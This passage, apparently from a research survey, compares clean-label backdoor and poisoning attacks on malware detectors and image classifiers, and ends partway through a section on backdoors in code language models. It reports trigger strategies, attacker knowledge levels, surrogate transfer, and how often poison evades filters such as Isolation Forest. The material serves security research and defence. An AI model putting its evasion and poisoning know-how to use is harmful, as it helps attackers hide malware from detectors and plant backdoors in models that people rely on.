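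Severi and colleagues measured this trade-off with 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the training set, and 17 features that they could change in real programs. They then ran Isolation Forest, an algorithm that searches for unusual data points. Triggers made of rare values succeeded against LightGBM 41% of the time, but Isolation Forest found all 6,000 poisoned files. A common combination of values succeeded only 17% of the time, and Isolation Forest found 204 of the files. Against the neural network, rare values succeeded 59% of the time and Isolation Forest again found all 6,000 files, while the common combination succeeded 15% of the time and it found 175.

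The common combination's weakness may be partly due to the short list of features available to it. When the attacker could use any 32 features against the neural network, the common combination succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 80% and 88% for the two versions of the rare-region strategy. Some of that success may have been evasion, because such triggers can work well without any poison.

To study the choice of values separately from the other two choices, Utomo and colleagues kept the trigger features fixed and tried each method of choosing values both with randomly chosen benign samples and with samples that resembled malware. The victim was a LightGBM classifier trained on EMBER 2018 or on the part of EMBER 2024 that covers 64-bit Windows programs. They poisoned 1% of the training data and repeated each test three times. The table gives the average attack success rate for five of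 the methods and the share of the poisoned samples that Isolation Forest found.

| Values chosen for the trigger | 2018, random samples | 2018, malware-like samples | 2024, random samples | 2024, malware-like samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 78%, all found | 98%, all found | 16%, all found | 99%, all found |
| Values that occur together in benign files and favour the benign class | 47%, 0.1% found | 87%, none found | 7%, 1% found | 72%, 3% found |
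| Values with little influence that often occur together | 29%, 4% found | 79%, 1% found | 11%, 3% found | 99%, 10% found |
| Values near the top of each feature's usual range | 46%, 26% found | 94%, 6% found | 10%, 23% found | 93%, 29% found |
| Values taken from representative benign files | 6%, almost none found | 43%, none found | 3%, none found | 67%, none found |

With random samples from EMBER 2018, the results show the expected trade-off between success and visibility. Rare values gave the strongest of the five attacks but also the most visible. Co-occurring values had a success rate about 30 percentage points lower and almost escaped the filter. These numbers are rough because the success rate of rare values had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across runs.

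The choice of samples often mattered more than the choice of values. On EMBER 2024, no method in the table succeeded more than 16% of the time with random samples. Using malware-like samples with the same rare values raised the success rate from 16% to 99%. The filter found all of the rare-value poison in both cases, so the malware-like samples did not make the attack harder to detect.

Using malware-like samples also made the trade-off between strength and stealth much milder. On EMBER 2024, values that had little influence and often occurred together matched the success of rare values, and the filter found only 10% of the poison. The same method was less reliable on EMBER 2018, where its success averaged 79% with a standard deviation of 19 points. Values near the top of the usual range did better on that dataset, with 94% success, and the filter found 6% of the poison. An attacker who can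 choose both the values and the samples well may therefore be able to stay hidden with little loss of strength.

How well the poison hides also depends on the filter. Utomo and colleagues tried another filter, which looks for dense clusters instead of unusual points. It found 27% to 44% of the poison from the two methods that had combined high success with low detection, and 64% to 77% of the poison from the most visible methods. This study and the one by Severi and colleagues both made detection easier by restricting the filters to 32 selected features. When Severi and colleagues ran Isolation Forest on EMBER's full feature set, it found only about 1% of the poison. "All found" in the table therefore applies to a defender who already has a good idea of which features to check.

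The 2026 study overwrote numbers in feature vectors without building any real files. A real program may not be able to take on the chosen values. For example, its size can usually be increased without breaking it, but not reduced. Severi and colleagues tried to put two of their triggers into 100 harmless programs. One trigger failed in 25 of them and the other in 33, mostly because the program was already larger than the trigger required.

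## One attack tested with less and less knowledge

Severi and colleagues measured how much weaker their attack on malware detectors became as the attacker lost access to the model, the training data and the features. Tian and colleagues credit them with the first study of clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers, and later papers use their attack as a baseline. Stronger attacks have appeared since the study was presented at USENIX Security in August 2021, so its numbers are most useful for comparing attackers with different levels of access.

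### Two detectors and five attackers

The researchers used the first version of EMBER, which describes each Windows program by 2,351 features. Its training set contains 600,000 labelled programs, half of them malicious, and its test set contains another 200,000. They attacked two models, LightGBM with 100 decision trees and EmberNN, a four-layer neural network they built for the study. Before the attack, LightGBM missed 1.7% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.1% of benign programs, while EmberNN missed 1.1% and wrongly flagged 0.7%.

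The main measure is the poisoned model's accuracy on malware containing the trigger, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The researchers added the trigger only to malware that the clean model had caught. An accuracy of 100% therefore means the attack failed completely, and an accuracy of 30% corresponds to an attack success rate of 70%.

They defined five attackers:

| Attacker | Access to the model | Training data | Features it can change |
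|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Full | All | Any |
| Data-limited | Knows the architecture | 20% in the experiments | Any |
| Transfer | None, so it uses a surrogate model | All | Any |
| Black-box | Queries only | All | Any |
| Constrained | Full | All | 17 |

All five attackers know the feature set, and none can choose labels. The researchers also combined restrictions, for instance by giving the constrained attacker only a surrogate model.

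### Full access

With full access, an eight-feature trigger and 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) cut LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware to 2.8%. Accuracy was 40% with a four-feature trigger and 0.02% with a sixteen-feature trigger. The poisoned models' accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

These triggers combined the most important features with values that had little influence on the clean model. The same strategy was weaker against EmberNN, a neural network. Sixteen features left its accuracy at 37%, and the attacker needed 128 to reduce it to 1.7%. A combination of values already common in benign files worked better against EmberNN, reducing accuracy to 11% with sixteen features.

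Some of that success may be evasion. In one of the original checks, Severi and colleagues added triggers to benign files and ran them through the clean models. The clean EmberNN often misclassified nearly all of these files as malicious, except when the trigger was a common combination, which changed its accuracy by only about 0.3%. The other triggers therefore tended to make the clean network more likely to classify a file as malicious, so evasion is unlikely to explain their success, though it remains a possible explanation for common combinations.

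The same check matters to a company that runs new files through its current detector before training on them. If the detector suddenly flagged thousands of files that the antivirus engines had labelled benign, the company might investigate.

### Losing the model or most of the data

The researchers simulated an attacker with no access to the victim model by using each detector as the surrogate for the other. This is a fairly demanding test, because a neural network and a set of decision trees work very differently.

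In one test, the attacker used the common-combination strategy to design a sixteen-feature trigger on EmberNN, then used it against LightGBM. At a 1% poisoning rate, accuracy on triggered malware fell by about 82%, to roughly 18%. With full access to LightGBM, the same strategy and number of features had reduced accuracy to 0.06%. The attack was therefore about 18 percentage points less effective without access to the model, but most of the triggered malware still evaded detection. A trigger designed on LightGBM also transferred to EmberNN.

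Limiting the attacker's access to data weakened the attack even less. The data-limited attacker trained its own LightGBM model on 20% of the training set and used it to design a sixteen-feature trigger. The resulting accuracy differed by about 4 percentage points from the 0.02% achieved by an attacker with all the data.

A random fifth of a large dataset still shows fairly well which features matter and which values are rare. A value that occurs in 50 of 600,000 files would appear about 10 times in a sample of 120,000. But the sample came from the victim's own training set. An outsider who collects programs independently may get a different mix of software, which this experiment did not test.

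### Losing control of the features

The attackers described so far could change any feature, which is unrealistic because the program has to keep working. The constrained attacker could change only the 17 features that the researchers' software could alter in real Windows programs.

The fairest comparison is with the sixteen-feature triggers, because they are almost the same size. The table below shows accuracy on triggered malware when every attacker has full access to the model and the data and the poisoning rate is 1%.

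| Victim model | Values chosen for the trigger | Any 16 features | The 17 changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Rare values | 0.2% | 59.4% |
| LightGBM | Low-influence values | 0.02% | 55.8% |
| LightGBM | Common combination | 0.06% | 83.2% |
| EmberNN | Rare values | 33.5% | 41.0% |
| EmberNN | Low-influence values | 36.8% | 83.4% |
| EmberNN | Common combination | 11.1% | 84.6% |

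Against LightGBM, limiting the attacker's leverage turned an attack that almost always succeeded into one that failed more often than it worked. The success rate fell by 56 to 83 percentage points, depending on the strategy. It had fallen by about 18 points when the attacker lost access to the model, and by about 4 when the attacker lost four fifths of the data. The 83-point and 18-point drops are directly comparable because the strategy, victim model and poisoning rate were the same.

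A likely reason is that the unconstrained attacker could choose the features the model relied on most, while the constrained attacker could use only the 17 features that were changeable. The model may make little use of some of those 17, and knowing more about the model would not change that.

The results for EmberNN are less consistent. The rare-values strategy lost only about 7 points, while the other two strategies lost 47 and 73. The ranking of the restrictions also depends on how severe each one is. Cutting 2,351 features to 17 is drastic, whereas the transfer attacker kept the whole training set. Training the surrogate on poor data might have weakened the attack more.

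### Losing knowledge as well as control

The researchers then tested constrained attackers who knew less. The next table compares them with an attacker who had full access but could change only the same 17 features. The poisoning rate is again 1%.

| Attacker's knowledge | Victim model | Accuracy on triggered malware | Accuracy with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate of the other type | LightGBM | 54.5% | 55.8% to 83.2%, depending on the strategy |
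| Surrogate of the other type | EmberNN | 56.8% | 41.0% to 84.6%, depending on the strategy |
| Queries only | LightGBM | 44.6% | 55.8% with the same strategy |
| Surrogate of the other type and 20% of the data | LightGBM | About 89% | 83.2% with the same strategy |

The attacker with only queries estimated SHAP values from the model's answers. In *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, Severi (2024) describes this attacker as slightly weaker than one who can use the model's internal structure. But in the published results, accuracy was 11 points lower with queries alone, which suggests a stronger attack.

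That gap may be due to chance. When Utomo and colleagues tried the same strategy on a later version of EMBER with randomly chosen benign files, its success rate had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points over three runs. The 2021 result is good evidence that an attacker can use queries instead of inside access to the model, but weak evidence that queries work better. Severi notes that estimating SHAP values from queries takes a lot of computing time.

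The surrogate results are odder, because both triggers seem to have worked better when the attacker designed them on the surrogate instead of the target model. The researchers report using the most effective strategy from their earlier transfer tests. If that means the strategies they had used in those tests, the attack on LightGBM used a common combination designed on EmberNN, which left accuracy at 54.5%, compared with 83.2% for one designed on LightGBM itself. In the other direction, low-influence values chosen on LightGBM left EmberNN's accuracy at 56.8%, compared with 83.4% for values chosen on EmberNN.

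Chance could also explain part of these gaps, though they are large. Or the clean victim's SHAP values may be a poor guide to what the model will learn from poisoned data, which would fit the stronger results Tian and colleagues got by counting values. Either way, these runs provide no evidence that a constrained attacker gains much from seeing inside the model.

The attacker in the table's last row had the least knowledge. It had a surrogate of another type and a fifth of the training data, and it used the stealthier common-combination strategy on only 17 features. Accuracy fell by only 10.8% at a 1% poisoning rate, and by about 40% at 4%. An attacker with full access, using the same strategy and the same 17 features, lowered accuracy by only about 17% at 1%. Missing knowledge therefore explains roughly 6 points of the difference from the unrestricted attacker. Nearly all the rest comes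 from the 17-feature limit combined with a strategy that works poorly under it.

### More poison, real files and newer data

A more limited attacker can partly compensate by poisoning more files. Severi and colleagues found that the constrained attack on LightGBM worked about as well at 2% poisoning as the unrestricted attack did at 1%. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024), Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues reran the attacks on a random tenth of the EMBER training data. Without any defence, the two strategies that choose each value separately succeeded on average 34% of the time at 1% poisoning, 59% at 2% and 99% at 4%. The success rate of the common-combination strategy rose from 9% at 1% poisoning to 49% at 4%.

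Even these small percentages would mean a lot of work for the attacker, because commercial training sets are far larger than EMBER. To poison 1% of a set of 10 million programs, the attacker would have to prepare 100,000 files and get them all into the feed. At 4%, it would be 400,000.

The researchers also tested whether malware still works after a trigger is added, which the accuracy figures don't show. They tried to put one trigger for each model into 100 real malicious programs and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. For the LightGBM trigger, 23 programs could not take the required values, 30 took them but no longer appeared malicious, and 47 took them and still appeared malicious. For the EmberNN trigger, the corresponding numbers were 33, 23 and 44. Seven of the 100 original programs had also appeared harmless in the sandbox, so the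 triggers did not cause every failure.

The harmless programs were less affected than the malware. All those that could carry a trigger still appeared benign, and two commercial antivirus engines did not change their verdict on any of them. Malware authors can also write a program with the trigger in mind, so the losses among existing malware may overstate how hard the attack is for them.

The attack's success also depends heavily on the dataset. Utomo and colleagues tested it with randomly chosen benign files and 1% poisoning. Using low-influence values, it succeeded 70% of the time on EMBER 2018 but only 15% of the time on the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER 2024. The 2021 results, which also came from randomly chosen files, may therefore overstate how well the original method would work against a newer detector.

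### PDF files and Android apps

Severi and colleagues also tried the common-combination strategy on two other file types, and both attackers had limited leverage.

The PDF tests used Contagio, a dataset of 10,000 files with 135 features each, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, a 30-feature trigger cut the classifier's accuracy on malware carrying the trigger to 21% on average. At lower rates, results varied widely between runs, which Severi attributes partly to the small dataset. *Poisoning static malware classification*, a set of Northeastern University lecture slides on the study, gives a success rate of 75% at 1% poisoning.

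In the Android test, the attacker had no access to the victim model and only limited control over the features. The dataset, Drebin, contains about 129,000 apps and more than 545,000 features, each recording whether an app has a certain property. The attacker could add properties but not remove any, and could use only two of the eight groups of features. The researchers narrowed the feature set to 991, trained a LightGBM surrogate on those, and used it to design a 30-feature trigger. The victim was a linear support vector machine, which weighs and adds up features much like the simplified classifier described earlier. Its accuracy on triggered malware fell to 43% at 2% poisoning. According to the slides, the attack's success rate at 1% was about 40%.

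The attack therefore does not depend on one file format or type of model. The PDF and Android results are hard to compare with those for Windows programs, because the trigger sizes, poisoning rates and datasets all differ. It is also hard to say what share of the features a trigger needs. The PDF trigger used more than a fifth of them, but the Android trigger used fewer than one in 18,000 and still hid more than half of the malware at a 2% poisoning rate.

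### The knowledge that every attacker kept

Severi and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows only the feature space can mount a realistic attack. Their experiments don't quite show this, because even the weakest attacker they tested on Windows programs also had 20% of the victim's training set.

The larger gap is that the attacker knew the feature set in every experiment. The surrogates used the same features as the victim's model, and the attacker who relied on queries knew which features to ask about. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but consider the assumption partly justified, because some features are natural choices given the structure of executable files. They leave attacks that don't require this knowledge to future work.

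Tian and colleagues keep the assumption that the attacker knows the feature set, even for their weakest attacker, who knows neither the training data nor the type of model. They acknowledge that this may be unrealistic and explain that the attack relies heavily on known features.

The results therefore show that an attacker who knows the features may need to know little else about the model. They don't cover attackers who have to guess the features. Such an attacker could train a surrogate on the wrong features and then build a trigger from properties that the victim model doesn't use.

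## What a published feature set gives an attacker

Every attacker that Severi and colleagues tested knew the victim's feature set. This is realistic for several well-known malware detectors, because researchers have published the features. How much a publication helps an attacker depends on what it contains. Feature names reveal which properties the model measures. Extraction code also gives the exact rules for measuring them, so an attacker can compute the model's input for any file. Vectors computed from a large dataset show how common each value is among malicious and benign files, and a trained model shows how one particular classifier uses the features.

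Feature names alone don't fully specify how the values are computed. EMBER has a feature for the number of text strings in a program, but its code counts only runs of at least five printable characters. Another detector could use the same feature name with a different minimum length and get a different value for the same file.

### EMBER and EMBER2024

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes 1.1 million Windows programs using eight groups of features. Five groups come from the structure of the file: general information such as its size, the contents of its headers, the functions it imports, those it exports, and its sections, which are the blocks that hold code and data. The other three treat the file as plain bytes and record how often each byte value occurs, how byte values relate to the randomness of the surrounding data, and statistics about text strings.

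For each program, Anderson and Roth released these properties in readable form, along with a label, the month the file appeared and a hash that identifies it. They also released code that turns the properties into 2,351 numbers, code that extracts the same properties from any other Windows program, and a trained LightGBM model. They left out the programs themselves, because copyright protects many benign ones and because VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, doesn't allow customers to share the files they download.

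An attacker can partly work around the missing programs by running the extraction code on programs of its own. Anderson and Roth needed 20 hours on a 2015 laptop to compute all the vectors and another 3 to train the model, so an outsider could rebuild the published detector in about a day.

The second version of EMBER added features about data directories, the tables that point to particular parts of a program. According to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022), this brought the total to 2,381 features.

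In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released a much larger successor, with 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024 in six formats, including Android apps and PDFs. The vector now has 2,568 features. Some of the new ones describe a program's digital signature, and 88 record errors and warnings from parsing the file. The new version also looks for 76 kinds of text pattern, such as web addresses, up from four in the first.

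This release includes ready-made vectors, the extraction code and 14 trained classifiers. It also includes code for collecting and labelling a similar dataset, so the labelling rule is public. A file counts as benign if no antivirus engine flags it when VirusTotal scans it again at least 30 days after its first submission. It counts as malicious if at least five unrelated engines flag it, and the researchers discarded files that fell in between. A clean-label attacker can see which checks a poisoned program would have to pass to get into a dataset built this way.

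### Drebin and PDFrate

Drebin's features are easier to interpret than EMBER's. One Drebin feature, for example, records whether an Android app requests permission to read the user's contacts. Four of the eight feature groups come from the manifest, a file in which the app declares its components and permissions, and the other four come from the app's code. For many features, a reader can tell from the name alone what the app has to contain.

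PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files, uses only 135 features. Severi and colleagues used other researchers' published work both to extract these features, by following PDFrate's specification, and to change them, by adapting an existing research tool.

### How closely commercial detectors match

A published feature set helps an attacker against a commercial detector only to the extent that the detector uses the same features. Suciu and colleagues report that security companies often combine known features with undisclosed ones to make attacks harder. An early example is PE-Miner, a Windows malware detector that used 189 features. Its developers kept many of them secret, some under a non-disclosure agreement.

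There are also reasons to expect considerable overlap. All Windows malware detectors have to handle the same file format, and Anderson and Roth note that many ideas in research detectors stayed surprisingly similar from 2001 onwards. People in the industry also know EMBER well. Anderson and Roth created it at Endgame, a security company, and employees of CrowdStrike and Cisco helped write the paper on EMBER2024. In a sample of papers citing the original dataset, 18% of the affiliations were in industry. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes EMBER as a standard feature definition in academic work.

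These connections make it plausible that a commercial product measures many of the same properties. They don't show which ones, how the product turns them into numbers, or what else it measures. An attack's success rate on EMBER is therefore only a rough guide to how well it would work against a product.

### Reading a feature and setting it

An attacker with the extraction code can compute every feature of a file but can set only a few of them. In EMBER the main reason is hashing. Windows programs can import functions with practically any name, so EMBER can't have a feature for each. Its code uses a fixed formula to assign each name to one of 1,024 bins, and the features record what falls into each bin. Unrelated functions can end up in the same bin.

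Anyone with the code can compute a program's bins, but it is harder to find a change to the program that produces the desired numbers. Severi and colleagues considered this extremely difficult and dropped all the hashed features. According to Anderson and Roth, the bins for imports, exports and sections alone make up at least 1,558 of the 2,351 features, or two thirds. Another 512 features are shares of byte values, which must add up to one, so an edit that raises one share lowers others.

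That left Severi and colleagues with 35 features they could edit directly. Some depended on each other. For example, adding a writable section to a program also increases its total number of sections, so a trigger could require two values that no program can have at once. The researchers removed features that depended on more than one other feature, leaving 17 for their triggers.

| Feature set | Total features | Features that researchers treated as changeable |
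|---|---|---|
| EMBER, first version | 2,351 | 17 (Severi and colleagues) |
| EMBER2024, 64-bit Windows programs | 2,568 | 19 (Utomo and colleagues) |
| PDFrate | 135 | 30 (Severi and colleagues) |
| Drebin | About 545,000 | Hardware components and permissions, additions only (Severi and colleagues); the whole manifest, about 40% of features (Suciu and colleagues) |

EMBER2024 has 187 more features than EMBER 2018, but Utomo and colleagues counted only two more that an attacker could use in a trigger. Their count is less certain than that of Severi and colleagues, who tried out their 17 features on real files.

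These counts depend on tools as well as on the features. For PDFrate, earlier work had listed 35 modifiable features, but bugs in the editing tool forced Severi and colleagues to drop five. A better tool would let an attacker modify more features without any change to the detector. The two figures for Drebin differ because the researchers made different choices about which parts of an app they could safely alter.

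Suciu and colleagues also found that knowing a feature's name isn't always enough to build a working file that contains it. They tried to build 25,482 Android apps with chosen Drebin features and failed in 5,850 cases, almost a quarter, because the feature names didn't match the corresponding entries in the manifest. They then submitted the other 19,632 apps to VirusTotal. Of the 11,847 whose original versions still counted as benign, 89% kept a benign label after the changes. Most of the finished apps could therefore have served in a clean-label attack.

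An attacker's leverage, meaning which features they can influence, can matter a great deal even when they know everything about the model. Suciu and colleagues attacked a model that predicts whether an organisation will suffer a data breach, partly from its appearances on public blacklists of suspicious internet addresses. In two scenarios, their simulated attacker had full knowledge of the model but could influence different numbers of blacklist features. The attack succeeded 63% of the time when the attacker could influence more of these features and 5% of the time when they could influence fewer.

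### Hiding features, algorithms and data in turn

The most direct evidence on the value of knowing the features comes from Suciu and colleagues' 2018 experiments with their FAIL model, which separates knowledge of features, algorithm and training data from leverage. They limited one, or sometimes two, of these at a time and measured how often an attack still worked.

The StingRay poisoning attack has no trigger. It makes the model misclassify one chosen sample, the target, without altering it. If the target is a malicious app, the attacker finds benign apps that resemble it, copies about ten of the target's features into each, and gets them into the training data with their correct benign labels. After training on enough of these apps, the model associates the copied features less with malware and classifies the target as benign.

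The victim was a linear classifier trained on Drebin. Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 attacks under each set of conditions, each with up to 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set. The attacker tested the poison on a surrogate model and went ahead only if it worked there. In the table, the expected rate is the share of attacks that worked on the surrogate, and the actual rate is the share that also worked on the victim.

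| Limits on the attacker | Expected success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Uses a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Doesn't know the algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
| Has 10% of the training data | 69% | 27% |
| Has 43,865 similar apps instead of the training data | 36% | 29% |
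| Has 8,514 similar apps instead of the training data | 53% | 21% |
| Can change only manifest features | 32% | 32% |
| Can change only manifest features, and has 8,514 apps for training | 49% | 16% |
| Can change only manifest features, and has 851 apps for training | 73% | 12% |

Hiding features reduced this attacker's success the most. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded less than half as often as one who knew all the features but had only a tenth of the training data, even though the data restriction looks more severe.

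Hiding features limits what an attacker can change as well as what it knows, because it presumably can't copy a feature it doesn't know about. But having fewer features to change doesn't seem to explain the whole drop in the success rate. An attacker who knew every feature but could change only the 40% in the manifest still succeeded 32% of the time, while one who knew 60% of the features, and could have changed up to that many, succeeded only 12% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of features differ.

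An invented example shows how hidden features can make poisoning fail. Suppose the victim model gives the target a score of +3, where any score above zero means malicious. Features the attacker knows contribute +1, and hidden features contribute +2. The attacker's surrogate uses only the known features and gives the target +1.5. The attacker then adds enough poison to lower the known features' contribution by 2 in both models. The surrogate's score falls to −0.5, so the attack seems to have worked. But the victim still classifies the target as malicious, with a score of +1, because the hidden features still contribute +2.

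The gap between expected and actual success is itself a problem for the attacker. With 20% of the features, the attacker expected to succeed in 79% of cases but succeeded in only 3%, and could not tell from the surrogate that anything was missing. An attacker who can't query the victim model might discover the failure only after the poisoned data has gone into training.

### Why images gave a different result

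Hiding features from the attacker barely weakened the same poisoning attack when the victim was an image classifier. Suciu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with 100 targets and up to 64 poisoned images for each. They hid features by cropping the edges of the attacker's images. They also tested an existing evasion attack on a handwritten-digit classifier.

| What the researchers limited | Success of poisoning, photographs | Success of evasion, digits |
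|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 80% |
| Knowledge of the features | 63% and 71% | 3% and 7% |
| Knowledge of the network's design | 65% and 67% | 10% and 20% |
| Access to the training data | 62% to 69% | 18% to 19% |
| Which pixels the attacker could change | 70% to 78% | 4% to 80% |

No restriction changed the poisoning attack's success rate by more than 8 percentage points. With only 100 targets, differences of that size may well be due to chance. Suciu and colleagues also found random variation between training runs in their software.

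The edges of an image may be less specific to that image than its centre. An attacker who sees only the middle of a photograph of a dog still sees most of the dog. But the Drebin features hidden from an attacker might be the ones that make an app look malicious.

The image attacker also had an advantage unrelated to features, which was a much larger share of poison in the training data. The Android classifier trained from scratch on a large dataset in which the poison was a tiny share. The image classifier was already trained, and the researchers updated it with batches of 32 images. They tried poisoning 4, 16 or all 32 images in a batch and kept the proportion that worked best. That much poison could have compensated for a less accurate surrogate, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding features would fail to protect image models in general.

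The evasion results also don't show a simple contrast between images and malware. Hiding the edges of the digits cut the success rate from 80% to 7% or less, but evasion also became much less successful when the attacker lacked part of the training data or used a different network. The one exception was an attacker who could change 62% of the pixels and succeeded as often as one who could change all of them.

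### From a single target to a trigger

StingRay's success rates don't carry over directly to backdoors, because StingRay has to move one particular sample across the decision boundary using the features that sample already has. A backdoor attacker can instead choose a pattern that is rare in the training data and add it to many files. The poisoned files don't need to resemble a particular piece of malware.

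A backdoor attacker could therefore work from a much shorter list of features. An attacker who knew only the 17 changeable features in EMBER could still put the trigger into both the benign files and the malware, but would know less about which benign files to poison and how strong the trigger had to be.

The problem in the invented example applies to backdoors. Malware that contains a trigger keeps its other features, and the trigger has to outweigh all of them, including features the attacker doesn't know about. A surrogate without the unknown features could make the attack look stronger than it is. Suciu and colleagues used no triggers, so their experiments don't show how large this effect would be.

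### Partly secret and guessable features

The number of secret features in a detector is a poor measure of how much secrecy hinders an attacker. Suciu and colleagues hid 40% or 80% of the features by count. But a detector whose only secret feature is influential could be harder to attack than one with a thousand secret features it barely uses. A program's reputation score is a good candidate for such an influential feature, because it depends on information from outside the file. An attacker who worked out that the detector uses the score could still have trouble changing it.

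Other features, such as those that describe a program's headers and sections, are easy to guess from the file format. The Adobe Malware Classifier, an earlier free tool, provides some evidence of this. It used seven features, including the number of sections and the size of the debugging data, and Anderson and Roth note that the properties in EMBER are enough to recompute all seven.

An attacker who correctly guesses a feature still doesn't know the rule for computing it, which the published code contains, or the weight that the model gives it. File size has been in EMBER since the first version, so a guess that a detector uses it would have been right for every version. An attacker who guessed that EMBER looks for suspicious text would also have been right, but the increase from 4 patterns to 76 changed the model's input. Most guesses will also be limited to features inside the file.

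### Models that learn their own features

Some malware detectors, such as MalConv, have no feature list to publish, because they learn during training which patterns in the raw bytes matter. In a test by Anderson and Roth, MalConv caught 92.2% of malware at a false-positive rate below 0.1%, slightly less than the 93% that LightGBM caught using EMBER's features.

EMBER's feature list is more useful to an attacker than MalConv's raw bytes. EMBER's designers had already turned the bytes into properties that distinguish malware from other programs, and an attacker can use these properties to compare files and find benign programs that resemble malware. MalConv's features are the bytes themselves, which anyone with the file has. But an attacker can learn little from individual bytes about what the model will respond to, and the patterns it learns don't exist until training is over. This helps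 explain why the random byte sequences that D'Onghia and colleagues tried as a clean-label trigger never worked on MalConv.

For images, a public pretrained encoder can serve the same purpose. An encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Anyone can download and run one, just like EMBER's extraction code, although the individual numbers have no names.

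In *Diversity Matters*, Yang and colleagues used an encoder to choose which images to poison. Their attacker ran the clean training images through the encoder, grouped similar ones and took one typical image from each group. The idea is that a few poisoned images spread across the dataset teach the trigger better than several that are nearly alike.

In the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker poisoned 20 of 50,000 images, adding a small patch and a false label to each. The attack succeeded 98.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.2% when the attacker picked the images at random. Across five encoders, the average ranged from 95.5% to 98.3%. The selected images also worked against victim models with other designs, though the success rate dropped to about 90% for one type of transformer.

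The victim models didn't use any of these encoders, so an attacker can benefit from a published feature set that isn't the victim's own. The Drebin results seem to conflict with this, but the two attacks used features differently. In *Diversity Matters*, the features only helped the attacker select images, and the patch was made of pixels that the victim was certain to receive. StingRay's attacker built the poison from an incomplete list of features, so any missing feature could make the poison fail.

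Even without an encoder, the patch worked about four times out of five on CIFAR-10. The encoder made more difference on Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs, where it raised the success rate of the same kind of attack from 68% to 96%. This attacker had the full training set and control over the labels, and a contributor to a malware feed could not count on having either.

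## Open datasets, surrogate models and queries as substitutes for the model

An attacker who knows the features but has neither the model nor its training data can collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it and design the attack against that model. If outsiders can query the company's current detector, the attacker can also learn from its outputs.

### Designing a trigger on a surrogate

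*Defense That Attacks* (2025), a paper on evasion, calls an attack transfer-based when the attacker has full access to a surrogate and sends no queries to the target. The attacker can then compute how any small change to an input affects the surrogate's output. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker searches for a trigger that works on the surrogate, adds it to data that the victim is likely to collect, and relies on the trigger also working on the victim's model.

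Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, state the condition formally. Let *D_s* be the surrogate's training data, *D_v* the victim's clean data and *D_p* the poisoned examples that reach the victim. Write *x* ⊕ *t* for an input *x* with trigger *t*, and *y_b* for the answer the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the *t* that maximises

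P[*F_s*(*x* ⊕ *t*) = *y_b*], where *F_s* is a model trained on *D_s*

The attack works if the same trigger also gives a high value of

P[*F_b*(*x* ⊕ *t*) = *y_b*], where *F_b* is the victim model trained on *D_v* and *D_p*

even though *D_s* and *D_v* differ. The attacker never sees *D_v* and can't be sure how much of the poison will end up in *D_p*, because the victim may collect only some of it.

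Transfer can fail when the surrogate and the victim model differ in architecture, training settings or data distribution. But a backdoor depends less on a close match than evasion does, because poisoned examples can train the victim to respond to the trigger, while an evasion attack has to exploit something the victim already responds to. This may partly explain why Suciu and colleagues' poisoning attack on image classifiers still worked despite mismatches that made their evasion attack fail.

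### Android malware with less data or another network

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of poisoning on malware after Severi and colleagues' study. Its attacker wants to hide only one family of malicious Android apps, so the trigger is meant to work only in combination with characteristics that apps in this family share. To find the trigger, the attacker alternates between adjusting it and adjusting a local poisoned model, which serves as the surrogate and therefore already reflects the effect of the poison.

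The victim model was a neural network with 10,000 features and one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. The attacker had no control over labels and poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. The table shows how often malware belonging to three target families evaded detection when it carried the trigger.

| Attacker's surrogate | Mobisec | Leadbolt | Tencentprotect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data, same network | 97.9% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
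| 20% of the data | 92.9% | 77.7% | 90.6% |
| 10% of the data | 95.0% | 75.0% | 49.4% |
| Hidden layer of 32 neurons | 95.0% | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Hidden layer of 2,048 neurons | 99.2% | 94.7% | 96.8% |

Losing data hurt more than using a network of the wrong size. However, a wider or narrower version of the same network is a milder mismatch than the one between decision trees and a neural network in Severi and colleagues' tests. Trigger size also varied. For Leadbolt, the trigger had 18 features with all the data but only 4 to 6 with less, which could explain some of the drop.

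The success rates also don't show that the backdoor stopped being selective when the attacker designed its trigger on the smaller network. With full access, the Leadbolt trigger hid only 9% of malware from other families, but the one designed on the 32-neuron network hid 66%. Both hid the attacker's own malware equally well. The researchers had wanted a selective backdoor because an existing method was good at detecting models with Severi and colleagues' more general one.

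### Code models trained on a different dataset

Chang and colleagues tested a larger difference in data. Their victims were language models that read a Python function and suggest a name for it. The attacker pairs poisoned functions with a fixed name of its choice, so this is a dirty-label attack. The trigger is a set of new variable names in each function, chosen with the help of a surrogate.

The researchers compared their attack, STAB, with AFRAIDOOR, an earlier attack that also renames variables. They used three collections of public Python code: Py150, CodeSearchNet and PyTorrent. The next table gives the attack success rates at a 5% poisoning rate against PLBART, a public pretrained code model that the victim fine-tunes.

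| Victim's data | Surrogate's data | AFRAIDOOR | STAB |
|---|---|---|---|
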